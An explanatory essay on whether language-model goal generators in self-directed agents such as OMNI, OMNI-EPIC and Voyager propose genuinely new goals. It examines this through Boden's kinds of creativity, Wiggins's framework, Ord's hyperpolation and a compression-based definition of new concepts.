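# Language-model goal generators and the novelty of the goals they propose

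## What is a language-model goal generator, and what kinds of novelty could it show?

Most AI agents work on tasks that a person gives them, but some choose their own. The goal generator is the part of such an agent that proposes the next task, and since 2023 many researchers have used a language model for it. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of human text to predict what comes next in a passage. When prompted with a description of the agent's situation and a request for something new to try, the model outputs a task, such as "craft a stone shovel", "slice the potato", or "cross the bridge while its segments move". The agent attempts the task, some procedure determines whether it succeeded, and the model proposes another.

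One worry is that a language model trained on human text can only recombine ideas people have already had. To assess this worry, we need to define some terms, first for goals and then for novelty.

### Goals and the agents that set them

An agent needs both a description of its goal and a way to tell when it has reached it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description, such as a sentence or a target position, and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For the goal "run forward", z is the sentence, and R might report success once the robot has passed a certain point on the track. The procedure that decides whether the agent has succeeded is called the success check, and some designers keep it separate from the reward that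 trains the agent. The "run forward" example comes from *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), which rewards the robot for speed and a natural running movement along the way, while the success check depends only on where the robot ended up.

An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, "self", and *telos*, "end") is built to generate, pursue and learn to master its own goals. Colas and colleagues distinguish such agents from older curiosity-driven ones, which earn an internal reward for, for example, encountering something they failed to predict. Curiosity-driven agents can do this without ever representing a goal.

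"Open-ended" is a looser term. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) applies it to environments with no fixed end state, time limit or final objective. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines it more strictly. A system that produces a sequence of artifacts (here, tasks) is open-ended if the sequence is both novel and learnable to an observer who keeps trying to predict it. The observer's error in predicting artifact T after studying the first t artifacts is ℓ(t, T). The sequence is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], meaning that some later artifact is always harder to predict. It is learnable if E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T, meaning that studying more artifacts always reduces the expected error.

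A television showing random static fails the definition of open-endedness because the observer soon learns the statistics of static and is no longer surprised. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of static also fails, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Task lists can fail in the same two ways. "Collect two pieces of wood, collect three, collect four" soon becomes predictable, while randomly paired verbs and nouns give the observer nothing to learn. The definition also makes open-endedness relative to the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs novel and learnable, but a mouse couldn't understand them and a superintelligent alien would find nothing new in them.

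### The loop

The systems differ in detail but share a cycle. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) ran a version of it in a simulated kitchen, with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the goal generator. The prompt contained an instruction to help the agent learn as many interestingly different tasks as possible, a description of the kitchen and the agent's possible actions, and part of the archive, the stored record of tasks already tried. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, but could not yet find the bread or a plate, pick up the apple, or open the fridge. GPT-4's written reasoning was that the next tasks should involve simple handling of objects the agent already recognised, and it proposed slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and locating the coffee machine.

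It also wrote a success check for each. The check for the potato lists three conditions that must hold in turn: the potato is in view, the knife is in view, and the potato is sliced. None of them requires the knife to do the slicing, so a description can sound newer or richer than what its check tests.

Next a solver attempts the task. In the kitchen this is a separate neural network that learns by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). The result of the check goes into the record, and the next prompt reflects it. Faldor and colleagues add an interestingness filter before the solver starts. A second call to a language model compares the proposed task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly new. Tasks that the solver repeatedly fails also go into the archive, marked as failures, so that later proposals can take them into account.

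Systems differ in how much of the cycle they give to language models. In OMNI-EPIC, language models generate the goals, filter them, and write the code for each task's world and success check. The archive, the physics simulator and the reinforcement-learning solver are not language models, and the success check runs as ordinary code. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent in which GPT-4 also writes the programs that carry out each task, and a second GPT-4 instance judges the result. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind that follows the same pattern with newer models. One Gemini model sets tasks that look achievable from the current state, and another scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The agent itself is a fine-tuned Gemini.

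When language models propose a goal, screen it and judge the outcome, all three steps rely on the same concepts, inherited from human text. A goal novel enough to need a concept absent from that text would have to pass a filter and a check that also lacked the concept. A simulator or game engine can at least produce surprises that do not come from text.

The goal generator also has limited information about past tasks. OMNI-EPIC's prompt includes only a handful of archived tasks, those most similar to a randomly chosen one, because the models of the time could not process the whole archive. Nachkov and colleagues found that their agent, which keeps its own notes in a file, was prone to propose a finished task again if it had not written that task down.

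### Why designers turned to language models

Earlier systems could set their own tasks, but only by varying features their designers had chosen. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Five quantities define a course: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height of steps, the number of steps and the roughness of the ground. POET makes a new course by randomly changing some of these quantities in an old one, and keeps it if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers. The courses become very difficult, but they can never include anything the five quantities don't describe, such as a door.

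Templates allow more goals but have the same problem. The agent in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) imagines new goals by composing sentences out of ones it already knows. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, judged that this agent could imagine only slight variations on its training goals. Zhang and colleagues also used templates, in a grid of rooms where a task is a chain of up to five instructions, each of one of four types (go to, pick up, open, put next to). If we ignore which objects are involved, that gives 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 tasks, which anyone can list in advance.

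A larger set of predefined tasks delays the point at which novelty levels off. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. The novelty of its behaviour began to level off after about a month, partly because the task space was not rich enough.

The original OMNI paper considers what happens when a designer drops the menu and allows any task. Most tasks are far too hard for the agent, so designers had learned to favour those with high learning progress, meaning tasks on which the agent's success rate is currently changing. That still leaves endlessly many tasks that are learnable but pointless. An agent could, for example, keep improving forever at rearranging silverware into slightly different positions. Attempts to define worthwhile tasks with a formula go wrong because an agent that maximises a measure of novelty finds trivial ways to score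 well on it. Zhang and colleagues proposed using human judgement instead. People often write about what is interesting and what is dull, so a model that has learned from their text should be able to imitate that judgement.

They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, with 15 tasks they counted as interesting, 90 boring ones (such as "collect N wood", for N from 2 to 10) and 1,023 that the agent was bound to fail. An agent that drew tasks at random learned 4, including 3 interesting ones. An agent guided by learning progress learned 55, including 9 interesting ones. A third agent also used learning progress, but GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, labelled tasks as interesting or boring, and the boring ones became a thousand times less likely to be drawn. This agent learned 82 tasks, including 14 of the 15 interesting ones.

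The result is solid but limited. The experimenters decided beforehand which tasks counted as boring, and in the main test these were repetitive tasks. (They also tried synonyms and compounds of the interesting tasks, with similar success.) Recognising that "collect seven wood" adds little to "collect wood" is a much narrower ability than predicting what a person would choose to do next. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) points out that nobody had checked the broader assumption by comparing models' choices with people's, and reports a comparison that found a difference.

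The drawback of a filter that has learned human interests is that it will tend to pass what people already find interesting. Colas and colleagues accept this deliberately. They use the language model as a crude stand-in for human culture because, they argue, an agent learning in isolation would never arrive at goals people care about. These designs aim for goals that are both new and recognisably human, so it would be a little unfair to fault them for failing to produce alien ones. The designer also still has influence when an agent chooses its own tasks. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes of the whole line of research that an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress, and Nachkov and colleagues say much the same of system prompts, even one as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

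### Three kinds of novelty

In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three ways an idea can be new. Her scheme applies fairly easily to goals.

Combinatorial novelty (Boden writes "combinational") is an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas. Her example is cartoonists drawing Ken Livingstone, London's first elected mayor and a keeper of newts, with a newt's crest and tail. An invented example for a kitchen agent is "fill a row of mugs to different heights and play a tune on them". Mugs, filling and tunes are all familiar to the agent, but it has never had a task that combines them.

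Exploratory novelty depends on what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking whose rules allow some ideas and exclude others. Exploring the space means finding an idea that the rules always allowed but nobody had thought of. Boden compares this to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. If an agent's tasks all have the form "put these objects on that surface in this order", then "stack every plate upside down on the toaster, smallest first" is a new goal that the form already allowed.

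Transformational novelty comes from altering or dropping one of the rules that define a space of ideas, so that ideas become possible that nobody could have had before. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the example of the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Under the rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. Kekulé dropped that rule by proposing that it was one, which led to a whole branch of chemistry. In the kitchen, suppose every goal so far has described how things should look at the end. The goal "Set the kitchen up so that it keeps changing and returns to the same arrangement every minute" drops that rule. No final state would satisfy it, so the success check would have to follow the room over time. Once a goal no longer has to be an end state, clocks, routines and cycles of all kinds can be goals too.

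Boden concedes that the boundary between exploration and transformation is not sharp, since any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. Formal accounts face the problem of specifying a conceptual space exactly enough to settle such cases. In Boden's example of transformation, Kekulé took the familiar concept of a ring and lifted a rule about where it could apply. Transformation can evidently use existing concepts, so calling a goal transformational does not by itself show that it goes beyond recombination.

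In 2009 Boden thought that combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers, because they lacked the knowledge of the world that makes a combination apt. Language models now have that knowledge. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) asked 35 models and 75 people to find associations, analogies and blends between unrelated things, and nearly every model outscored the people on each task. The dispute is now about transformation. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that agents built on language models can combine and explore but cannot yet transform a conceptual space.

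An idea can be new to whoever has it without being new to the world. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. In Boden's terms, the comparison is psychologically creative because it is new to the girl, but not historically creative because Shakespeare made it first. Similarly, the tuned mugs might be new to the agent, but people have played tuned glasses for centuries.

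The distinction is harder to apply to a language model. We can be fairly sure what a particular twelve-year-old has read, but a large language model was almost certainly trained on *Macbeth* and on much else that nobody can list from memory. An agent's archive may contain nothing like a proposed task even though its goal generator's training text contains that task nearly word for word. The filters described above compare proposals only with the archive, so they can show only that a task is new to the agent.

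We don't yet know whether goal generators have proposed any goal that goes beyond recombining concepts found in human text. If they haven't, the next question is whether this limit comes from the particular loops people have built or applies to any model that learns from human text.

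## What would count as a goal outside the space of human concepts?

To judge whether a goal lies outside human concepts, we must first choose a reference space, which is the set of ideas we compare the goal with. Two people can agree on every fact about a goal and still disagree about whether it is new, because they have different reference spaces in mind.

### One goal, four reference spaces

Colas and colleagues list "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer" among the goals of LMA3, the autotelic agent they built around a 2023 version of ChatGPT. The agent acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients.

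The narrowest reference space is the list of goals built into the environment. LMA3 had no such list, but Colas and colleagues wrote one for comparison by applying the game's actions to its objects. It has 69 goals, such as "slice the red apple" and "open the fridge". Tidying is not among them, so by this measure it is outside the space. But this is a very low bar, because a list of 69 goals leaves out almost everything. The game always let the player pick things up and put them down again, so tidying required no new actions.

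Even transformational novelty is easy to achieve if the reference space is small enough. In *Universe of Thoughts*, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) divide the conditions of a problem into fixed requirements and changeable rules, then have a language model alter the rules, which they call transformational reasoning. One of their problems is to design a traffic policy for a one-lane bridge. With GPT-4o, the method performed best on this problem and on another about electricity tariffs. The label fits Boden's definition, since the rules of the problem define a space and the model changes them. But people have long changed traffic rules, so leaving the space of one bridge problem is not evidence of leaving the space of human concepts.

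We could instead compare the goal with the system's seed tasks, prompts and archive, which together cover everything it started from and has tried since. The prompts for LMA3 contain the example "do the dishes", broken down into picking up a plate, putting it in the sink and washing it. Compared with that example, the tidying goal is only modestly new, since it is another household chore paired with the action that carries it out. The same goal stops being new once the archive contains something like it. Novelty also depends on how we compare goals. Colas and colleagues point out that different verbs, such as "grab" and "pick up", can describe similar behaviour, so comparing wording alone will count some old goals as new.

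Judgments of novelty can also overlook part of what a system started with. Faldor and colleagues gave OMNI-EPIC three seed tasks: cross a coloured bridge with gaps, climb some stairs, and kick a ball into a goal. They observe that the system went on to propose moving platforms, buttons and levers, although the seeds contained no dynamic objects. (The ball does move once the robot kicks it.) But the paper's appendices contain code for a boat that starts when the robot presses a button and a door that opens with a lever. If the language model saw that code in its prompt, buttons and levers were new relative to the seeds but not to everything the system started with.

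At the other extreme, the reference space could be everything that anyone can express in English or Python. Colas and colleagues say LMA3's possible goals are all those expressible in language. Faldor and colleagues note that Python is Turing complete, which means that a Python program with enough time and memory can carry out any computation, and so in principle can create any computable environment. No goal generator can leave this space, because its output is English or Python. The space includes the tidying goal and every goal that any future system or civilisation could write down. A goal such as "make the guests feel welcome" may fall outside Python because no program can check it properly, but it is still an English sentence, and nobody could state a goal that fell outside both.

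The last option is the set of concepts present in human text. Tidying, knives, drawers and the habit of keeping knives in drawers all appear there many times, so the goal is inside this space. The space is much smaller than the set of everything expressible. For example, writers in 1800 had the words to explain entropy, but nobody had thought of it yet. The worry that language models can only recombine existing concepts is about this space. This space is the hardest of the four to define, because nobody can list its concepts, it grows every day, and any particular model has learned only from text written before its training ended.

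A more basic difficulty is that any goal can be described in familiar words, so we need a way to tell a new concept from a new arrangement of old ones. Several researchers have tried to make this distinction precise.

### Rules for a space and rules for searching it

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, begins with a universe, U, that contains every possible concept, including abstract and half-finished ones. Three sets of rules apply to it:

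- R determines which members of U belong to the conceptual space, C.
- T determines how a particular creator gets from the concepts it already has to new ones.
- E determines which concepts are valuable.

Boden had not separated the rules (R) from the techniques (T). To show the difference, Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonise a tune in the style of Bach at first sight, with a student trying it for the first time. Both work under the same rules about what counts as Bach-style harmony, but their techniques are very different. A creator with a poor technique may be unable to reach some concepts that the rules allow.

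The framework fits goal generators well. For a kitchen agent, R might require every goal to describe an arrangement of kitchen objects. T is the prompted language model together with whatever part of the archive it is given, and E is the interestingness filter. If someone rewrites the prompt or swaps in a newer model, the agent may start proposing new kinds of goal even though R hasn't changed. The space of allowed goals is then the same as before, and the old generator was just bad at finding these ones. Wiggins calls such a change T-transformational. Boden's transformational creativity corresponds to a change in R, as when Kekulé allowed carbon atoms to form rings. Chemists could still judge his proposal by the old E, which was whether a theory explained the chemical data.

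Even a change in R may be minor, adding just one concept to the space and leaving everything else as it was. Exploration under unchanged rules can also find something extraordinary. In their study of combinatorial creativity, Schapiro and colleagues class move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo as exploratory because it followed the existing rules. Wiggins adds that an outside observer often can't tell from the result which rules changed, which further blurs Boden's boundary between exploration and transformation.

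His main result is that transformation is exploration one level up. R and T are themselves expressions in a language, so we can treat that language as a new universe, with its own rules for which rule sets are well formed, how to get from one to another, and which are worth having. Changing the rules for kitchen goals is then a search through possible rule sets, using the same machinery that searches for goals. A new rule set is valuable if it allows at least one new concept that is valuable under E.

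This makes transformation less mysterious, but it also makes "outside" harder to define. Whatever rule a goal breaks, a critic can describe a larger space in which breaking that rule was an ordinary step. The critic can then do the same at the next level, a possibility Wiggins raises but leaves for later work. At the limit, the conceptual space is as large as U. Wiggins notes that exploration could then reach any point, so transformation would add nothing. The set of everything expressible had the same problem. A claim that a goal lies outside therefore has to name the space, because no goal is outside every space.

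Wiggins also considers what happens when T produces a concept that breaks R. He calls this aberration, a deliberately negative word that reflects the hostility changes of artistic style often meet. If E values the aberrant concept, a sensible response is to revise R to include it. This only works if E is partly independent of R. A filter that accepted only arrangements of kitchen objects would reject every aberration, good or bad. A language model is a better filter because it can approve a goal unlike anything in the archive, but it still depends on human text, which is also the source of the generator's concepts.

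### How much depends on the rule that changes?

In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) propose a measure of the size of a rule change. They represent a conceptual space as a graph in which each node is a constraint on what the space allows, and an arrow runs from each constraint to any other it presupposes. The arrows never form a loop. Constraints that presuppose nothing are axioms, and all others are rules. The transformative potential of a constraint is the number of constraints that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

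They prove that, in any such space with at least one rule, the constraint with the greatest transformative potential is an axiom. The rule with the most dependents, like every rule, presupposes some other constraint, u. The rule and all its dependents therefore depend on u, so u has at least one more dependent than the rule. No rule has that many, so u must be an axiom.

One of their examples is relativity. Newtonian physics assumed that space and time are absolute, and its formula for momentum, p = mv, depended on this. Once Einstein replaced that axiom, the formula had to become p = mv/√(1 − v²/c²), which is close to the old one only at speeds far below that of light.

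We can draw a small graph for the kitchen as well. Suppose the axiom is that a goal describes a final state. Three rules depend on it: the success check looks only at the final state, the agent's reward measures how close it is to that state, and the agent can stop once it gets there. A goal of keeping the kitchen in a cycle that repeats every minute violates the axiom, so all three rules have to change. The goal of putting the potatoes in the dishwasher fits the axiom and all three rules, though it is odder in some ways.

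The measure has limits. The count depends on how finely someone divides up the rules, and the proof covers changes to existing constraints but not additions. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that their theory may suit formal fields such as mathematics best. The main problem for our question is that the theory measures how much a change affects, which has little to do with whether the change requires a new concept. Two of the paper's examples needed only concepts that people already had, as Kekulé's ring did. Astronomers moved the centre of the universe from the Earth to the Sun, and mathematicians removed Euclid's postulate about parallel lines.

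### Generalising into a new dimension

Another approach is geometric. Suppose every example we have seen lies on a straight line on a sheet of paper. Interpolation means estimating what lies between the examples, and extrapolation means estimating what lies further along the line. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) gives the name hyperpolation to estimating what lies elsewhere on the paper, off the line.

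Ord's general definition uses the convex hull and the affine hull of a set of points. The convex hull contains all weighted averages of the points, and the affine hull is the smallest flat space that contains them, such as an infinite line or plane. Predicting the value at a new point is interpolation if the point is inside the convex hull, extrapolation if it is outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, and hyperpolation if it is outside both. Ord thinks hyperpolation is closely connected to Boden's transformational creativity, which can add a dimension to a conceptual space.

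It may seem impossible to say anything useful about a direction in which none of our examples vary. Ord shows that it can be done. Suppose that scientists have measured a wavy curve along a line and worked out its equation:

f(x) = cos √(x² + 400)

The 400 looks arbitrary. If they replace it with y², they get cos √(x² + y²), which is cos r, where r is the distance from a central point. This is a pattern of circular ripples, and the original curve is its slice along the line y = −20. The guess may be wrong, since infinitely many surfaces contain the same curve, but it is reasonable because the whole pattern is simpler than the slice. An agent might do something similar with goals. If all its goals have described the kitchen at a single moment, it might come to see each as a slice of some longer routine, and then set itself a goal about the routine.

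Applying the definition to language is harder. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that the chance of a new sample falling inside the convex hull of the old ones approaches zero as the number of dimensions increases, unless the number of samples grows exponentially. Programs usually represent a sentence as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, each of which is a dimension. Even a dull new sentence will therefore probably fall outside the convex hull, so being outside it does not make a sentence unusual.

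The affine hull has the opposite problem. Three points on a sheet of paper are enough for it to cover the whole sheet, unless they lie on a line. In d dimensions, d + 1 points are enough, unless they all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions. The affine hull of a few million sentences will therefore normally fill a thousand-dimensional space, which makes hyperpolation impossible by definition. Ord suggests extending his idea to curved surfaces that the data lie near, which would avoid both problems, but nobody knows how to find such a surface for human concepts.

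Ord also gives an example in which the answer depends on the reference space. Some models take a photograph and generate the next few seconds as video. Relative to the photograph, this is hyperpolation, because the model has added the dimension of time. But developers trained these models on many videos, and Ord presumes that the models learn to do this mostly by interpolating and extrapolating from those. Similarly, LMA3's tidying goal may add something that was missing from the game, but ChatGPT had many examples of tidying to learn from.

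In 2024 Ord thought that generative models were still poor at hyperpolation, and he found it suggestive that none had produced a new result in mathematics or science. That evidence is now out of date, since Franceschelli and Musolesi (April 2026) cite a new formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 derived. They consider this closer to extrapolation and maintain that language-model agents do not yet hyperpolate. However, they also suspect that nobody can build a general test for transformational creativity, because designing the extra dimensions it requires would itself take transformational creativity. Their negative verdict therefore rests mainly on an argument about how language models work. There are few measurements to compare it with, and *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) describes transformational creativity as understudied.

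### When does a new concept pay for itself?

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, propose a definition that comes closer to something we could calculate. In their definition, a good primitive (a concept treated as a single reusable unit) shortens many descriptions and makes some previously unsolvable tasks solvable.

Take a family of tasks and a limited budget for searching for solutions. For each task, find the length in bits of the shortest solution that the search can discover within the budget, and if it discovers none, count the length as infinite. Now add a new primitive to the language and do the same again. Cao and Yang call the primitive generative if it meets two conditions:

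- Amortised compression: the cost of describing the primitive, plus the total length of the solutions that can use it, is less than the total length of the solutions without it.
- Feasibility extension: some tasks that had no solution within the budget now have one.

In an example with invented numbers, a kitchen agent has words for objects and locations but no concept of a thing being "in its usual place". It has ten tidying tasks, and each solution takes 40 bits because it must specify where everything goes, for a total of 400 bits. With the new concept, each solution takes 25 bits and describing the concept takes 60, so the total falls to 250 + 60 = 310 bits. With only three tasks, the concept would raise the total from 120 bits to 75 + 60 = 135. The concept saves 15 bits per task, so it leaves the total unchanged at four tasks and lowers it at five or more. The compression condition thus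 excludes names for things that rarely come up.

Suppose we add an eleventh task, whose shortest solution is 70 bits long without the concept and 45 bits long with it. Suppose also that the agent's budget lets it search all solutions of up to 50 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of candidates, so searching up to 70 bits would take about a million times as much work. The agent can therefore solve the task within its budget only if it has the concept, which satisfies the feasibility condition.

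However, the definition has a flaw. If we include the eleventh task in the family, the total without the concept is 400 plus infinity, and the total with it is 60 + 250 + 45 = 355. The compression condition holds, but it would also hold if the concept took a million bits to describe and helped only with the eleventh task, since any finite number is less than infinity. The agent could even store the entire solution to that task under a single name and call it a concept, which the condition was supposed to prevent. The definition can also reject an excellent concept. If a twelfth task remains unsolved with or without the concept, both totals are infinite, so the total with the concept is not less than the total without it.

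The simplest fix is to measure compression only on tasks that the agent can solve both with and without the concept, and to test feasibility separately on the rest. In the example, the concept passes because it saves 90 bits on the ten original tasks and makes the eleventh solvable. The stored solution fails because it saves no bits on the original ten.

The drawback of this repair is that it rules out any concept that is useful only for new tasks. Such concepts matter a great deal to Cao and Yang, who use the term "verifier gap" for the difficulty of judging a concept whose value will show only in tasks that nobody can yet state. An alternative is to assign a large but finite penalty to each unsolved task. Concepts that help only with new tasks could then pass, but the result would depend on the size of the penalty someone chose.

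### A strong standard and a weak one

Even a concept that passes both conditions can be defined in the old language. In the example, the 60 bits describe "in its usual place" in terms the agent already had. We could replace the concept with that description wherever it occurs, and every solution would still work, though it would usually be longer. The eleventh task already had a 70-bit solution in the old language. The new concept changes what the agent can find within its budget, but not what it can express.

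Whether a goal goes beyond recombining human concepts depends on which of two standards we adopt. A goal meets the strong standard only if it needs a concept that cannot be defined from inherited ones. It meets the weak standard if it uses a new, reusable concept that makes previously unreachable goals reachable, even if that concept can be defined from inherited ones.

The strong standard follows from reading "mere recombination" literally, because a definition is a combination of existing concepts. But it excludes most of what people regard as conceptual progress. Cao and Yang's own examples of new primitives include the matrix, which abstracts arrays of numbers, and entropy, which physicists first defined using heat and temperature. Some concepts that we learn through our senses may be exceptions, since no definition would convey the colour red to somebody who had never seen it.

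A goal generator that outputs only text would struggle to demonstrate a concept that existing words can't define. If the model explained its new word using existing ones, it would have defined the concept, and if it didn't, nobody could write a success check for the goal. The strong standard, which requires such a concept, therefore has much the same problem as the set of everything expressible, and we learn very little about language models in particular when they fail it.

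The weak standard compares a goal with the concepts in human text and then applies the two repaired conditions. It is still hard to meet. Playing a tune on mugs filled to different heights is an unfamiliar task for a kitchen agent, but it introduces no new concept that the agent could reuse. The goal of having a kitchen return to the same arrangement every minute breaks an important rule about what a goal can be, but people have had the concept of a repeating cycle for thousands of years. The tidying goal also fails because ChatGPT got the concept of tidiness from human text, even though that concept might well shorten many tasks in CookingWorld and make others reachable.

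A new word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a goal to fall outside the space of human concepts. Cao and Yang observe that people sometimes create a concept by giving an existing word a new and stable meaning, so a search for unfamiliar words would miss some of the best candidates. It would also find many new names for old ideas.

The weak standard is awkward because it depends on the agent's search budget. If the agent in the example could search solutions of up to 70 bits, it would solve the eleventh task without the new concept, so the concept would no longer count as an extension. A concept can therefore meet the standard for an agent with little computing power but not for one with a lot. Anyone who claims that a goal meets the weak standard needs to state which tasks they considered, which concepts they counted as inherited, and how much searching the agent could do without the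 new one.

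## What goals did Voyager set itself in Minecraft?

Most of Voyager's goals were to obtain things that Minecraft's designers had already put in the game, such as a stone pickaxe, iron armour or a bucket of water. In 2023 it was impressive that an agent could choose such goals by itself and in a sensible order. However, Voyager's prompt excluded many goals that might have been inventive, so its goals are weaker evidence than one might hope of what language models can invent.

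Minecraft's world is made of blocks. Players dig up materials and turn them into items using fixed recipes. The game has no final objective, but its tools form a technology tree. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron, and an iron one to mine diamonds.

### How Voyager chose its next task

Wang and colleagues call Voyager's goal generator an "automatic curriculum". Whenever Voyager completed a task or gave up on one, it prompted GPT-4 for the next. The prompt began with an instruction to help a player who wanted to "discover as many diverse things as possible", complete a wide variety of tasks, and be the best Minecraft player in the world.

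The prompt then described the agent's current state: its inventory and equipment, the blocks and creatures within 32 blocks of it, the chests it had seen, the type of landscape, the time of day, and its health, hunger and position. All of this was text, because the version of GPT-4 then available could not take images. The prompt also listed the agent's completed and failed tasks.

Voyager also gave GPT-4 general advice about Minecraft, written as questions and answers. GPT-3.5, which was cheaper than GPT-4, wrote five to ten questions suited to the situation, such as what items a player can find in a sparse jungle. It then answered them, optionally using a Minecraft wiki. GPT-4 then wrote out its reasoning and named one task.

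GPT-4 received some of this information only after the agent had made progress. The prompt included nearby creatures after the agent had completed 5 tasks, the full inventory after 7, the landscape after 10, and the questions and answers after 15. Wang and colleagues delayed this information so that the agent would begin with basic skills, which makes them partly responsible for the sensible order of its goals.

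The curriculum ran at a temperature of 0.1, to encourage diversity, and the rest of Voyager ran at 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely next word. Since 0.1 adds very little randomness, most of the variety in Voyager's goals must have come from changes in the agent's surroundings and record.

After GPT-4 proposed a task, Voyager had up to four attempts to write a program that completed it. Voyager saved successful programs in a skill library, and later programs could call them. For example, the stored program for smelting iron calls another program to make a furnace if the agent has none. The curriculum prompt included the list of completed tasks but not the programs, so the library influenced goals only indirectly, by making harder tasks achievable.

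### What the prompt ruled out

The full prompt contains eight numbered rules. One asks GPT-4 to act as a mentor, and the others restrict the task it can propose:

- The task must be a single short phrase in a format such as "Mine [quantity] [block]" or "Craft [quantity] [item]". The other listed verbs are smelt, kill, cook and equip.
- It must be specific about which resources to collect, what to craft or which creatures to kill.
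- It must not be too hard for the agent's current resources and skills.
- It should be "novel and interesting", which the prompt explains as looking for rare resources, upgrading equipment with better materials and discovering new things.
- It may repeat an earlier task only if necessary, for instance to collect more of a resource.
- It must not involve building or digging a shelter, even at night, because the agent should keep exploring.
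- It must be possible to verify from the player's status. This rules out all placing, building, planting and trading.

The format allowed other verbs, since the list of verbs ends in "etc." The skill library contains programs for filling a bucket with water and catching five fish, which don't fit the listed verbs but are ordinary things to do in Minecraft.

The last rule, a ban on building, excluded the most goals. Players use Minecraft's blocks to make houses, sculptures and machines, many of which the game's designers never imagined. Voyager couldn't see what it had built, so its text-based success check couldn't reliably judge a building. When people supplied the visual feedback or broke the job into steps, Voyager did build a house and a portal. The ban therefore reflects the limits of what the agent could check, and isn't evidence of what GPT-4 could think of.

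Wang and colleagues didn't test other wordings of the prompt, so it is hard to say how different the goals would have been under a looser one. The agents in *Is this machine playing?* had no such rules, and they spent much of their time stacking blocks and arranging them into letters and pictures. But they also used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and their simulated island had very few objects, so the prompt is only one possible reason for the difference.

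### What the results measure

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 rounds of prompting each, and it obtained an average of 63 different items. They compared it with three other ways of running a language model as an agent: ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action; Reflexion, which adds reflection on past mistakes; and AutoGPT, which splits a large goal into smaller ones. They instructed all three to explore the world and get as many items as possible. AutoGPT did best of these, with 11, 22 and 25 items in its three trials. Voyager's average was about 3.3 times AutoGPT's.

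The table gives the average number of rounds each agent needed to reach each level of the technology tree, with the number of successful trials in brackets.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | never |
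| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |

Voyager was clearly better than the alternatives, but three trials are too few to say precisely by how much. The claim that it reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster comes from dividing AutoGPT's 92 by Voyager's 6, and the 92 has a spread of plus or minus 72. The diamond result comes from a single run.

Another experiment shows that GPT-4 was good at ordering tasks, but it doesn't test whether GPT-4 could invent them. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's curriculum with a random one, the number of items Voyager obtained fell by 93%. The random curriculum drew its tasks from 101 items that Voyager had already obtained, so every target was something GPT-4's curriculum had led to before. The main difference was the order, which matters because an agent told to make a diamond sword before it has a pickaxe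 will waste its time.

Voyager also did better than a curriculum the researchers wrote by hand. But that curriculum had only ten steps, from "Mine 3 wood log" to "Mine 1 diamond", so it was unlikely to produce a large variety of items.

All these measures count progress through content that the game's designers made. An agent could score highly without ever having an original goal, and pursuing one would raise its score only if that happened to yield a new item.

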